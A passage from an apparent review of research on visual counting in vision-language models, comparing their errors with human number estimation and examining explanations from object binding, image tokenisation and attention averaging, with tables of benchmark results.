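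These slopes are weak evidence because the test covers only ten numbers and drops the error-free ones, which for GPT-4V were often the first four. With about six points on a line, the data can fail to rule out a slope of 1 without giving it much support. GPT-4V's slopes of 1.23 for fast cards and 0.73 for dots are about equally far from 1, but only the first counts as scalar variability.

Rounding causes another problem, especially for models more precise than these. The estimator with $w = 0.05$ obeys Weber's law perfectly before it rounds, but rounding hides nearly all of its variation at five objects and much less at ten. A line fitted to its whole-number answers from 5 to 10 has a slope of about 1.4, so the test would probably reject it. With $w = 0.15$, the slope is slightly below 1, and the distortion hardly matters. For today's more precise models, a useful version of the test would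 need larger numbers of objects.

The spread may also have a different source in models than in people. A person who sees the same display twice may give two different estimates. A model that always picks its highest-scoring token gives the same answer to the same image, so all of its spread comes from differences between images. Even a slope of exactly 1 would then show only that the model's errors vary more from image to image when the sets are larger, and would be little evidence of internal noise.

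### Comparison with an ideal human observer

*Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025), the journal version of the study, replaces the slopes with a comparison of confusion matrices, tables of how often a model gives each answer to each true number. It correlates each model's matrix with that of an ideal human observer that makes no errors up to four and estimates larger sets with a Weber fraction of 0.15. It also adds LLaVA-1.6 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to the models tested.

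Their normalized absolute error divides each miss by the true number before averaging, so a miss of one counts for more at three objects than at ten:

$$\text{NAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|p_i - y_i|}{y_i}.$$

| Model | Exact accuracy | NAE | Correlation with ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V | 74% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
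| Gemini Pro | 60% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 37% | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2 | 29% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| ViLT | 28% | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The baseline for these correlations is about 0.8, which is how strongly a model that named every number correctly would correlate with the ideal observer. By the rounding formula, the ideal observer is right on about 62 percent of images of 1 to 10 objects. The baseline is still high because both are always correct for one to four objects and favour the correct answer for larger numbers. Gemini Pro exceeds 0.8 most clearly, and its accuracy is also very close to the ideal observer's. LLaVA-1.6 is barely above 0.8, while BLIP-2 and ViLT are well below it. On this measure, a model eventually becomes less human-like as its counting improves, which may be why the most accurate model does not have the highest correlation.

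Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores match, to within rounding, those expected from an estimator with a Weber fraction of $w = 0.05$, which would be exactly right on 89 percent of images of 1 to 10 objects and have a normalized error of 0.014. A model that counts the objects but occasionally misses one could score the same, so the match shows only that no special mechanism for small sets is needed to explain these averages.

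Testolin and colleagues interpreted the results differently, using criteria from research on how children learn to count. Under these criteria, an "$n$-knower" answers $n$ for at least 67 percent of displays of $n$ objects and for fewer than half of other displays. The two Qwen models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro all met the criteria for 4-knowers. Because subitizing can explain exact answers up to four, the researchers concluded that current models cannot count at all.

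The label only weakly supports such a strong conclusion, because the published scale stops at four. In the 2024 version, GPT-4V had the same 74 percent accuracy and was a "six-knower", a stage children do not pass through. They go from knowing four numbers to understanding counting in general. To reach 89 percent overall, Qwen2.5-VL-72B must have been right on at least 82 percent of the images with five to ten objects, even if it made no errors below five, so its mechanism, whatever it is, still worked above four.

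The human number sense is also thought to work the same way for all kinds of objects. To test whether the models do this, Testolin and colleagues compared each model's confusion matrices for different kinds of object. The lowest correlation between any two matrices was 0.87 for GPT-4V, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.70 for Gemini Pro, but 0.27 for BLIP-2 and 0.04 for ViLT. ViLT's answers for butterflies, for example, might be almost useless for predicting its answers for dots. Gemini Pro sometimes failed to identify what to count. Asked how many things were in a picture of a single apple, it answered two, an apple and a white background. The researchers discarded these replies.

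### The direction of the errors

The simple estimator overestimates and underestimates equally often, but the models do not. Testolin and colleagues tested seven models on five kinds of object and found clear underestimation in 16 of the 35 combinations, clear overestimation in 3 and no clear bias in the other 16. For some models, the direction of the bias depended on the object. LLaVA-1.6's answers were too high for people and too low for butterflies, and Gemini Pro's were too high for fast cards and too low for all other images.

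Jia and colleagues report undercounting in much newer models. When there are too many dots to count accurately, all nine models tested in 2026 mostly answer too low, including the Gemini models with exact-counting ranges of 150. A model that overlooks objects would produce this bias, and so would an estimator whose scale runs low for large sets. People also tend to underestimate crowded displays. Undercounting is therefore evidence against an unbiased estimator, but it is consistent with several other explanations, some human-like and some not.

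### Size, density and larger numbers

A range of 1 to 10 makes it hard to tell whether relative precision stays constant. The NumerosityVLM test of Fu and colleagues extends to 100 objects, though the seven models had to choose from a list of numbers. The test uses twelve quantities, and each one above 5 is roughly 1.45 times the one before. Its 10,800 images vary in how the objects look and how much of the canvas they occupy.

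This variation matters for the comparison with people because their judgments of number shift with the size of the items, their density and the area they span. Larger sets usually cover more of the canvas, so a model might rely on total area without representing number. The table gives the average accuracy of the four stronger and three weaker models under the six conditions.

| Condition | Objects | Stronger models | Weaker models |
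|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 by 50 pixels, placed at random | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Fixed total area | smaller as their number grows | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Fixed spread | more densely packed as their number grows | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Silhouettes | baseline objects as flat coloured shapes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | baseline objects as coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | the same dots without colour | 80.9% | 17.8% |

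Both groups of models did slightly or considerably better when total area was fixed, which should have hurt them if they had relied on it. However, fixing the total area at 250,000 square pixels also makes the objects in small sets much larger. Four objects are each 250 pixels wide, compared with 50 in the baseline, and the sizes match only at 100 objects. CLIP, one of the weaker models, shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a baseline object is about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one of its patches. The weaker models may have gained 12 points simply because larger objects are easier to detect.

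Fixing the spread made no significant difference to either group. Of the changes in appearance, only the flat silhouettes clearly worsened the stronger models' performance, and removing shape and then colour improved it again. All these effects are small compared with the differences between models. The effect size (partial $\omega^2$) was 0.005 for the condition, 0.001 for the kind of object, and 0.325 for the choice of model.

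But the list of answers makes this a poor test for the kind of bias that people show. A model that always picks the option nearest to its estimate will choose 29 for any estimate between 23.5 and 37.5. If an image has 29 objects, their size or density could shift the estimate by 15 percent in either direction without changing the answer. The results show that size and spread have little effect on the options the stronger models choose, but the underlying estimates could still be biased.

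The spacing of the options is more useful for testing Weber's law because the larger levels grow by a roughly constant ratio, so an estimator with a constant Weber fraction should do about equally well on all of them. An estimator that had Jevons's fraction of 0.12 and chose the nearest option would be right about 87 percent of the time on 5, 7, 11 and 18 objects and 90 percent on 29, 46, 74 and 100. Its normalized error would stay between 0.03 and 0.04.

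| | 1 to 4 objects | 5 to 20 objects | 20 to 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models, accuracy | 94.9% | 85.6% | 52.2% |
| Stronger models, NAE | 0.02 | 0.04 | about 0.17 |

Up to 20 objects, the stronger models Fu and colleagues tested perform almost exactly like this estimator. Beyond 20 they do far worse, with about four times the normalized error. Revkin and colleagues measured an average Weber fraction of 0.23 when people named the number of dots in tens, and even with that fraction an unbiased estimator would choose correctly about two thirds of the time. The models' relative precision falls as the sets grow, whereas under Weber's law it would stay constant. This is better evidence against a human-like estimator than the slopes for 1 to 10 objects, although the result is an average over four models, and one of them may still follow the law.

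Fu and colleagues also report that all seven models underestimate sets of more than 50 objects, and that the underestimation starts at larger set sizes in the stronger models. Part of this bias comes from the list of answer options. If all twelve levels are available as answers, no answer can be too high for an image of 100 objects, and only one can be too high for an image of 74. Random choices from the list would average 25, also far below 74. For the strongest models, the undercounting of dots without answer options is more convincing evidence of a bias.

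### Favourite answers and round numbers

Some models give the same few answers whatever the image contains. ViLT and BLIP-2 favoured 4 and 6. In the 2024 version of their study, Testolin and colleagues suggest that these answers correspond to common spatial layouts that may be over-represented in the training data. The weaker models in NumerosityVLM also repeated a small set of answers, and their wrong answers missed the true number by an average of 239 percent. An undercount can't miss by more than 100 percent, so many of these errors must have been large overestimates of small sets. The stronger models' wrong answers missed by an average of 34 percent, about the distance to a neighbouring answer option.

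A model's tendency to repeat one answer also disrupts the test for scalar variability. If a model answers 6 to nearly everything, its answers have almost no spread, and that spread need not grow with the number of objects. This may be why no line fitted BLIP-2's answers.

For larger sets, the most frequent answers tend to be round numbers. *How AI Counts Things*, a Substack essay, describes experiments with dot images on xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The researchers posted the two underlying papers and their data on GitHub. They read every reply themselves, because a script can pick the wrong number out of a long answer. All three models were often exact on small sets, but beyond about four dots their answers spread more widely as the number of dots increased.

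Between 25 and 40 dots, each model's most common answer rose in steps, staying at one value and then jumping to a higher one. Grok had the longest step, with 25 as its most common answer for every true number from 25 to 35. Gemini and Llama had shorter steps.

People round their estimates too, and *How AI Counts Things* presents the resemblance as close. But rounding alone can't explain Grok's answers. A person who rounds to the nearest five moves a whole-number estimate by at most two, so someone who sees 35 dots and says 25 must have estimated 27 or less before rounding. Either Grok's estimates were also much too low, or its answers depended only weakly on the image.

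The essay's explanation is anchoring and adjustment, in which a person starts from an initial value and adjusts it too little. This describes Grok better than rounding does. But a human anchor need not be a round number. One participant in the human research the essay cites could not move away from a first guess of 34.

The preference for round numbers may come partly from captions. Testolin and colleagues extracted the numbers of countable objects from the captions in two large training collections, Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. Large numbers were much rarer than small ones, but the frequency of multiples of ten fell less sharply. If round numbers are more common in captions than in the true object counts of photographs, guessing 30 rather than 31 would be a good strategy for a model when the count is uncertain. This could account for a general preference for round numbers, but it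 does not explain why Grok would answer 25.

Human estimation involves more than making a noisy estimate and rounding it. In *Comparative judgements and higher cognitive processes in human numerosity estimation*, participants saw masked dot patterns for 100 milliseconds. When asked how they had reached their answers, they described comparing the pattern with earlier examples and counting dots from visual memory. Surveys and preregistered experiments linked these strategies to some of the estimation patterns that psychologists had attributed to a dedicated sense of number.

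*Decision-level processes in rapid numerosity estimation* (Solstad, Kaspersen, Romijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing a display with a reference whose number is known changes both people's estimates and how much they vary. It also reports that counting from memory extends the range of exact answers, and that dividing the dots into parts biases answers with respect to prime numbers, perhaps because a prime number of dots can't be divided into equal groups. Some human error patterns may therefore not come from the approximate number system, so even a close match between a model's errors and people's would not establish that the model has anything like that system.

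Reasoning changes the errors but does not eliminate them all. In one of the essay's comparisons, with reasoning off, Grok answered 25 for every image of 24 to 31 dots. With reasoning on, its answers began to follow the true number but still clustered around preferred values, including 22 at the low end. For an image of 26 dots, it divided the image into five regions, counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3, and correctly added these to get 23.

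*How AI Counts Things* attributes the three missing dots to the boundaries between regions, where people also miss items when they divide up a display. When the dots were coloured in distinct groups, Grok's answers rose from around 23 to the correct 26 in five different layouts, which supports this explanation. But colour also makes the groups easier to tell apart, so the model may have miscounted within the regions rather than at their edges. Its written tally also may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

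Other models did not share these errors. Four reasoning models were tested 40 times on images of each of six different numbers of dots. GPT-5.5 was right every time. The other three gave varying answers that were mostly too low, though some of Qwen's were as high as 100. Training on human text and images therefore does not by itself give reasoning models a human-like error pattern.

### Numbers without images

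A vision-language model also has to connect images with number words, and its language decoder often starts as a text-only model, such as Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5. If scalar variability came from the number words themselves, a vision-language model might inherit it without learning anything about the spread of visual estimates.

Two studies of text-only transformers, the type of network behind most language models, suggest that it does not. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave models sentences containing numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the distances between the resulting internal vectors. In both main models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at every layer in the main analysis. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, as Weber's law predicts.

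That spacing did not guarantee human-like judgments. Cacioli also asked the models which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's answers gave a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range, but Mistral's did not.

The second study, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), tested the spread. It placed each number in five different sentences and measured how far the five internal vectors lay from their average. Under scalar variability, this spread should grow in proportion to the number, with an exponent of 1. In Llama, Mistral and an untuned version of Llama, it shrank slightly as the numbers grew. The average exponents were between −0.03 and −0.05, and between −0.09 and −0.21 along the direction that best separated small numbers from large ones. The exponent was negative in all 16 layers of the main analysis in every model.

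A number's frequency in text predicted the spread of its representations, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. Cacioli suggests that small numbers occur in more varied contexts than large ones, which would spread out their representations. On this view, the human pattern requires a capacity limit that transformers lack.

The models in these results were given written numbers and no images. Variation across five sentences is also only a stand-in for noise, because a transformer that processes the same sentence twice should produce essentially the same vectors. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat logarithmic spacing inside a vision-language model as evidence of human-like estimation, since text models have the spacing without the growing spread. If a vision-language model's errors did grow in proportion to the number of objects, the more likely source would be how it processes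 images or learned to match them with numbers.

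## Experiments that vary the objects while holding the number fixed

Several studies have changed the colour, shape, arrangement or familiarity of objects without changing how many there are, and vision-language models' counting accuracy can shift by more than 40 percentage points. A limit on number alone can't explain these shifts, because it would make eight black squares exactly as hard to count as eight shapes in eight colours. The best-developed alternative explanation comes from research on how people tell objects apart.

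### The binding hypothesis

Campbell and colleagues attribute counting errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which colour, shape and place belong to which object. They compare two ways to represent a scene. A system could have a dedicated representation for every combination of features, such as "red triangle" or "green circle". With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 representations, and nothing it learned about red triangles would carry over to red circles. Or it could represent colours and shapes separately and combine them as needed, which takes only 20 representations and generalises much better. Campbell and colleagues call this second scheme compositional and suggest that training on huge, varied datasets pushes models towards it.

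Sharing features causes a problem when several objects are in view at once. A green square and a red circle activate the same features ("green", "red", "square" and "circle") as a red square and a green circle. Unless the system also records which colour goes with which shape, it can't distinguish the two scenes.

People avoid this problem by attending to objects one at a time. When they are rushed or distracted, they sometimes report illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in a display that contains only a green square and a red circle. Campbell and colleagues propose that vision-language models share features between objects as people do but cannot attend to the objects one at a time. If so, the models should make the same kinds of errors as rushed people, and those errors should depend on the mix of features in the image as well as the number of objects.

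A model can swap the colours of two shapes, which is a binding error, and still count two shapes correctly. Its count goes wrong when it fails to individuate objects, either by merging two into one or by registering one twice. To link binding to counting, Campbell and colleagues assume that objects with the same colour and shape overlap most in the model's representations, so these objects should be the hardest to keep apart.

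### Variety, search and split images

Campbell and colleagues used counting images with four levels of object variety. The objects all had the same colour and shape, differed only in colour, differed only in shape, or each had their own colour and shape. Accuracy was highest when both features differed, lowest when neither did, and in between when only one did.

The hypothesis predicts this order, but it could also arise if the models were counting their own descriptions. A model can easily keep its place while listing different objects, such as a red star, a blue cross and a green circle, but for eight identical squares it has to write nearly the same phrase eight times. Variety may therefore have helped the models keep track of their own text rather than see the objects better.

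In a second experiment, the four proprietary models from the counting test had to decide whether a target was present among 4 to 50 distractors. In the easy version, the target was the only green shape among red circles. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so it shared its shape with some distractors and its colour with the rest. All four models were perfect on the easy version with any number of distractors. On the hard version, their accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and dropped substantially as distractors were added. The result was the same with rendered spheres and cubes.

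The models could solve the easy version by checking whether the image contained any green at all, so perfect scores with 50 distractors don't show that they represented 50 separate objects. The decline on the hard version doesn't prove that crowding makes each object harder to bind, either. Suppose a model mistakes each distractor for the target with a fixed probability $p$, whatever surrounds it. With $n$ distractors and no target, the probability of a false alarm is

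$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one error is about 5 percent with 5 distractors and 40 percent with 50, so accuracy would fall steeply even if the objects did not interfere with each other. But the experiment does show that models make mistakes about combinations of features when they make none about a single feature, as the binding hypothesis predicts.

Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list everything in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They measured the risk of confusion by counting sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, and might lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more of these sets.

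The counting experiment requires a somewhat different kind of interference. The description errors come from objects that match only partly, but the hardest images to count contained objects that matched completely. A model can't pair a colour with the wrong shape when every object is a green X. Both results may reflect shared representations, but the description errors aren't direct evidence that identical objects merge.

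The most useful comparison for separating number from interference uses a visual analogy puzzle with three pairs of objects. The models saw either all six objects in one image or each pair in its own image. GPT-4V named all the features correctly in 85 percent of puzzles with one image and 100 percent with three. GPT-4o's accuracy on the relations between objects rose from 88 to 98 percent with separate images. The number of objects was the same both times, so

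putting them all in one image made the task harder. Interference is only one possible reason, because separate images also show which objects are paired and may give the model more visual tokens per object.

### Models that do worse with varied objects

The dot and polygon scores from Che and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that variety generally helps. The models replied with only a number, and the table gives their exact accuracy.

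| Model | Black dots | Multicoloured polygons | Computer-generated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% |

Black dots share both colour and shape, so on the binding account they should be harder to count than multicoloured polygons. Only LLaVA-1.5 does better on the polygons, and some of that gain may come from giving more usable replies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 22 points lower on the polygons, where its counts are off by an average of 0.94 objects, compared with 0.25 on the dots.

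Che and colleagues attribute the better results on realistic images to the models' training data, which presumably contain far more photographs than plain shapes. This explanation fits the results for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. It doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts dots as well as it counts objects in photographs, unless plain dots were also common in its training data. Polygons differ from dots in both outline and colour, so we can't tell from these scores alone which change caused the drop.

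Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* They used images of up to 50 objects, kept every object in place and changed one property at a time. The table gives the average error as a share of the true number. The generic question was how many distinct objects the image contained, and the colour question was how many objects of a named colour it contained.

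| Model | Generic question: one colour | Generic question: multicolour | Colour question: one colour | Colour question: multicolour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.19–0.34 | 0.55 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.07–0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.08–0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.07–0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.31 |

With the colour question, all four models did worst on the multicolour images. With the generic question, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL clearly did worst on them, while InternVL3 counted multicolour objects as well as those of any single colour. The colour question may have caused some of the errors, because a request to count "multicolor" objects has no sensible answer if each object had one colour and only the set was mixed. Naming a colour could also increase errors when the objects all looked the same, as with cross-hatched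 objects, where it raised Kimi-VL's error from 0.08 to 0.70.

All the objects in an image had the same shape, so the amount of variety can't explain the effects of shape. With the generic question, Kimi-VL's error was largest for triangles, at 0.32, while InternVL3's was smallest for them, at 0.07. The triangles were in the same places for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps from the shapes in their training data or the way their encoders represent corners.

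In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the objects' colours but kept their shapes the same. Random colours clearly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V but substantially reduced that of Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B. The models had to reply with only the counts, so GPT-4o can't have improved by describing the objects first. Colour variety seems to help some models distinguish objects within the image.

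The task and the shapes therefore explain only part of the conflict. Qwen2.5 models did worse with mixed colours in all three studies, although the 32B version did so clearly only when the question mentioned colour. This consistency suggests that the way Alibaba built or trained these models is partly responsible. Varied colours might still reduce interference in every model, but some models may lose more accuracy than they gain because they are bad at detecting coloured shapes. To find out, researchers would also need to measure how well each model detects a single object of each kind.

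### Counting two or three kinds at once

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues ask models to count triangles, squares and circles separately. Each image contains one, two or three of these kinds, with 1 to 20 objects of each. On images with only one kind, even Qwen2.5 72B, the best of the eight models, was right just 60 percent of the time, so the researchers' conclusion that models count reliably in this case is generous.

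Qwen2.5 72B got 56 percent of the counts right with two kinds of object and 45 percent with three. As the number of kinds rose from one to three, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 58 to 54 to 30 percent, and GPT-4o's from 44 to 39 to 23 percent. But the average number of objects also rose, from about 10 to 21 and then 31 or 32, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing kinds from the effect of crowding. It would be fairer to compare images of 20 objects divided among one, two or three kinds.

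Even so, accuracy fell by only 4 to 9 points in all eight models when a second kind of object was added, although the average image then held twice as many objects. If everything in the image competed for a few places, the second kind should have lowered accuracy far more. When counting one kind, the models can apparently ignore many objects of the other. Adding a third kind lowered accuracy by another 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and another 16 for GPT-4o, so this ability has limits in some models.

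Guo and colleagues also told the models to count one kind of object at a time, as a person might. Qwen2.5 72B then scored 35 percent. They compare this with its original 60 percent, but that score comes from images with only one kind of object. The required answer format also didn't let the models write down their steps, so this is a poor test of whether serial counting would help.

### Tasks that take people longer

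People's response times can show how much serial work an image demands. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on images of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapped their neighbours by 60 to 80 percent, and they either all had the same colour or each had a different one. Each of these four conditions had 100 images for each number of shapes. People counted at their own pace but were told to be quick.

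Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers over all numbers, followed by the percentage for eight shapes only. The standard models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The reasoning models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| | Separate, same colour | Separate, different colours | Overlapping, same colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
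| People | 98.7 / 96.9 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 69.9 / 73.5 | 71.8 / 73.9 |
| Standard models | 85.0 / 58.5 | 91.3 / 75.0 | 43.9 / 9.5 | 61.7 / 14.5 |
| Standard models, told to count one by one | 89.2 / 70.9 | 96.0 / 78.4 | 41.3 / 6.0 | 61.1 / 18.1 |
| Reasoning models | 95.6 / 79.2 | 99.7 / 99.3 | 43.9 / 8.7 | 72.1 / 29.3 |
| o3 with image tools | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 10 | – / 28 |

Overlap also hurt people's performance, but they did no worse with eight overlapping shapes than on average. The standard models' accuracy fell to about 10 percent when eight overlapping shapes had the same colour. Budny and colleagues argue that people spend more time on such images and attend to the shapes one by one, and that models have no similar visual process.

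They support this with a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy. But response times rise steadily and model accuracy falls steadily between one shape and eight, which almost guarantees a strong correlation whatever the cause. A better test is a task without counting, in which people and models had to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. The correlation across 37 geometric concepts was −0.73, which suggests a difficulty that is not specific to number. However, people were also less accurate on the concepts that models found hard, so response time may reflect general difficulty rather than serial work.

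People and models differ most in how they respond to colour. Giving overlapping shapes different colours raised the standard models' accuracy by 18 points and people's by only 2. Budny and colleagues suggest that different colours let a model count the shapes in words, by writing "the blue shape" and "the yellow shape". If that is right, written reasoning should help most when every shape has its own colour and is separate from the others.

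The results support this only in part. Reasoning models were almost perfect on separate shapes of different colours and no better than standard models on overlapping shapes of the same colour. But they gained 11 points on separate shapes of the same colour, which have no distinctive names. Budny and colleagues report no significant improvement on overlapping shapes, yet accuracy on overlapping shapes of different colours rose from 62 to 72 percent, and the 95 percent intervals don't overlap. The comparison was also between different models, not the same models with and without reasoning, so some of the gains may come from better vision.

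With tools for cropping the image, o3 counted eight separate shapes correctly in all 50 images of each colour condition. On overlapping shapes, it did no better than reasoning models without tools. A crop can isolate a separate shape but not one that lies mostly across another. Serial counting seems to help only when the model can pick out the next object, whether by its position, its colour or a crop.

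### When the model already knows the answer

Models can miscount parts of familiar objects even when the number is well within every model's range. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Other images showed car and shoe logos, flags, chessboards and game boards with small changes, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. People checked the images and rejected unclear ones.

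The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17 percent, and it was only 1 percent for three-legged birds and 2.5 percent for five-legged mammals. Across all the altered images, 76 percent of their answers matched the fact that Vo and colleagues expected the models to remember, such as two legs for a bird.

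A capacity limit can't explain why a model fails to count three legs, or why the wrong answers cluster on a value that researchers can predict without looking at the image. The perfect scores on the unaltered images don't show that the models can count legs, because anyone who knows that birds have two legs can answer correctly without seeing the picture. Tests that use ordinary photographs of familiar objects may therefore overstate how well a model counts.

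Other changes that kept the number of legs or stripes the same support this explanation. Removing the background from the altered images raised accuracy by 21 points. Printing the subject's name in the image, such as "Adidas" on the four-stripe logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Image resolution had little effect. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 percent on a subset of questions, but accuracy was lower again with the longest reasoning.

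The misleading expectation can also come from the image itself rather than from training. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that fit the pattern instead of the number shown. The models could not have memorised these grids, because the researchers invented them for the test.

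Errors of this kind may also have different causes inside the network. *CounterCount* (2026) tests the same conflict with features such as ears and wheels, and contrasts this with the work of Che and colleagues, who used images that don't contradict what a model already knows. A circuit that explains how a model counts black dots may not explain why it reports two legs when shown a three-legged bird.

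## Theoretical limits from tokens, attention and training data

Changing the objects in an image can raise or lower a model's counting accuracy, but it doesn't show which part of the model causes the errors. Researchers have blamed the way models split images into tokens, the way attention combines those tokens, and a shortage of training captions that state larger numbers.

These explanations make different predictions. If tokens are the problem, errors should depend on the objects' size, spacing and position on the token grid. If attention is the problem, neighbouring numbers should become harder to tell apart as they grow, even when every object is clear. If the training data are the problem, errors should depend on how often each number appeared in training, whatever the layout of the image.

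### Objects that do not fit the tokens

Qwen3-VL cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges them two by two, so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a black disc 14 pixels wide lands at a random position. An object of width $s$ falls entirely inside one cell of width $p$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{p-s}{p}\right)^2.$$

Only 1.6 percent of discs fall entirely within a single 16-pixel patch. Merging patches raises the share that fall within a single token to 32 percent, while 49 percent extend across two tokens and 19 percent across three or four.

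But merging can also put several objects into one token. If four discs sit in the four patches of one block, the model gets a single vector for all of them. Seven discs can occupy from 2 to 28 tokens depending on where they land, so the number of non-blank tokens is a poor guide to the number of discs.

Information need not be lost when several discs fall in one patch or one disc is divided between patches. A token is a long vector that could record four discs just as well as one, and the vision encoder passes information between patches, so it can put a divided disc back together. However, the model has to learn to do both.

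Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, tested how much splitting slows that learning. They trained small vision transformers, which process images as patches, on the kind of black-dot images used in Che and colleagues' *Counting Circuits*. The discs were 14 pixels wide and the patches 16. When every disc sat in the centre of a patch, a simple classifier on the encoder's output identified all numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly after one pass through the training images. Reaching the same accuracy took 9 passes with discs at random positions and 14 with discs on the edges between patches, so splitting delayed learning but didn't prevent it. Part of the delay comes from losing a shortcut, because with centred discs the encoder only has to count the patches that aren't blank.

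The researchers compared a four-layer vision transformer with a four-layer convolutional network on images of coloured polygons. A convolutional network slides small overlapping filters across the image, so it has no hard boundaries between patches. It reached 99 percent accuracy after 16 training passes, while the transformer was at 75 percent after 30. In a separate comparison, the transformer scored 97.7 percent on one to three polygons and 80.6 percent on four to ten. Adding a convolutional branch cut this gap from 17.0 points to 0.1. A control branch whose filters each covered a single position left a gap of 12.9 points, so most of the benefit came from combining neighbouring parts of the image.

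These encoders are tiny, and a large pretrained one may already have learned to join objects split across patches. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a control on a full-sized model, Qwen3-VL-32B. They drew Go stones exactly 32 pixels wide and aligned them with the model's tokens, so that each stone fit entirely within its own token. Accuracy still fell steeply beyond five black stones and was close to zero by 15.

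The same model has an exact-counting range of 7 on plain dots not aligned with its tokens. Perfect alignment therefore brought no visible advantage, although the boards also held white stones that the model had to ignore. For this model at least, counting fails at small numbers even without splitting or sharing.

Tokens can still limit counting when objects are very small. Deng, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a car that spans 15 pixels in an aerial image, less than half the width of a merged token. Enlarging the image threefold makes the car 45 pixels long. That may be why Qwen3-VL-8B undercounted much less in their small, enlarged views than in large views at the original resolution.

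Tokens, attention and training data do not easily explain a limit near four. If a model loses or duplicates each object independently with the same probability $q$, it counts $n$ objects correctly with probability $(1-q)^n$, ignoring errors that cancel. An accuracy of 99 percent at four objects would then mean 97.5 percent at ten, far better than most models achieve.

Sharing does get worse faster, because the number of pairs that could share a token grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. If $n$ very small objects fall at random among $T$ tokens, the probability that at least two share one is about

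$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{n(n-1)}{2T}\right).$$

A 768-pixel canvas gives 576 merged tokens. The probability that at least two randomly placed objects share a token is then 2 percent for five objects and 8 percent for ten, and it reaches one half at about 29. On a canvas half as wide, it reaches one half at about 15. If token sharing caused the counting limit, the limit should therefore change with canvas size even when the objects stay the same size, and it would be near four only on very small images.

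### Attention returns an average

The weights of an attention head add up to one, so the head outputs a weighted average of its input vectors, not their sum. If all the weight is on the dots and every dot has the same vector, the average is the same for two dots as for seven. The output can then carry information about the number of dots only if some weight is on something else, such as the background.

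Say that each of $n$ objects gets a weight of 1 before the softmax normalises the weights, and that the background gets a weight of $c$ in total. If the object tokens carry the value 1 and the background tokens the value 0, the head's output is

$$A(n) = \frac{n\cdot 1 + c\cdot 0}{n+c} = \frac{n}{n+c},$$

and one more object changes it by

$$A(n+1)-A(n) = \frac{c}{(n+c)(n+c+1)}.$$

With $c=1$, the output rises by 0.167 from one object to two, by 0.033 from four to five and by 0.009 from nine to ten. If a head instead spreads its weight evenly over all $N$ tokens, its output is $n/N$, so every object adds the same tiny amount, $1/N$.

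| How the head spreads its weight | 1 to 2 objects | 4 to 5 objects | 9 to 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background weight $c = 1$ | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Background weight $c = 10$ | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.026 |
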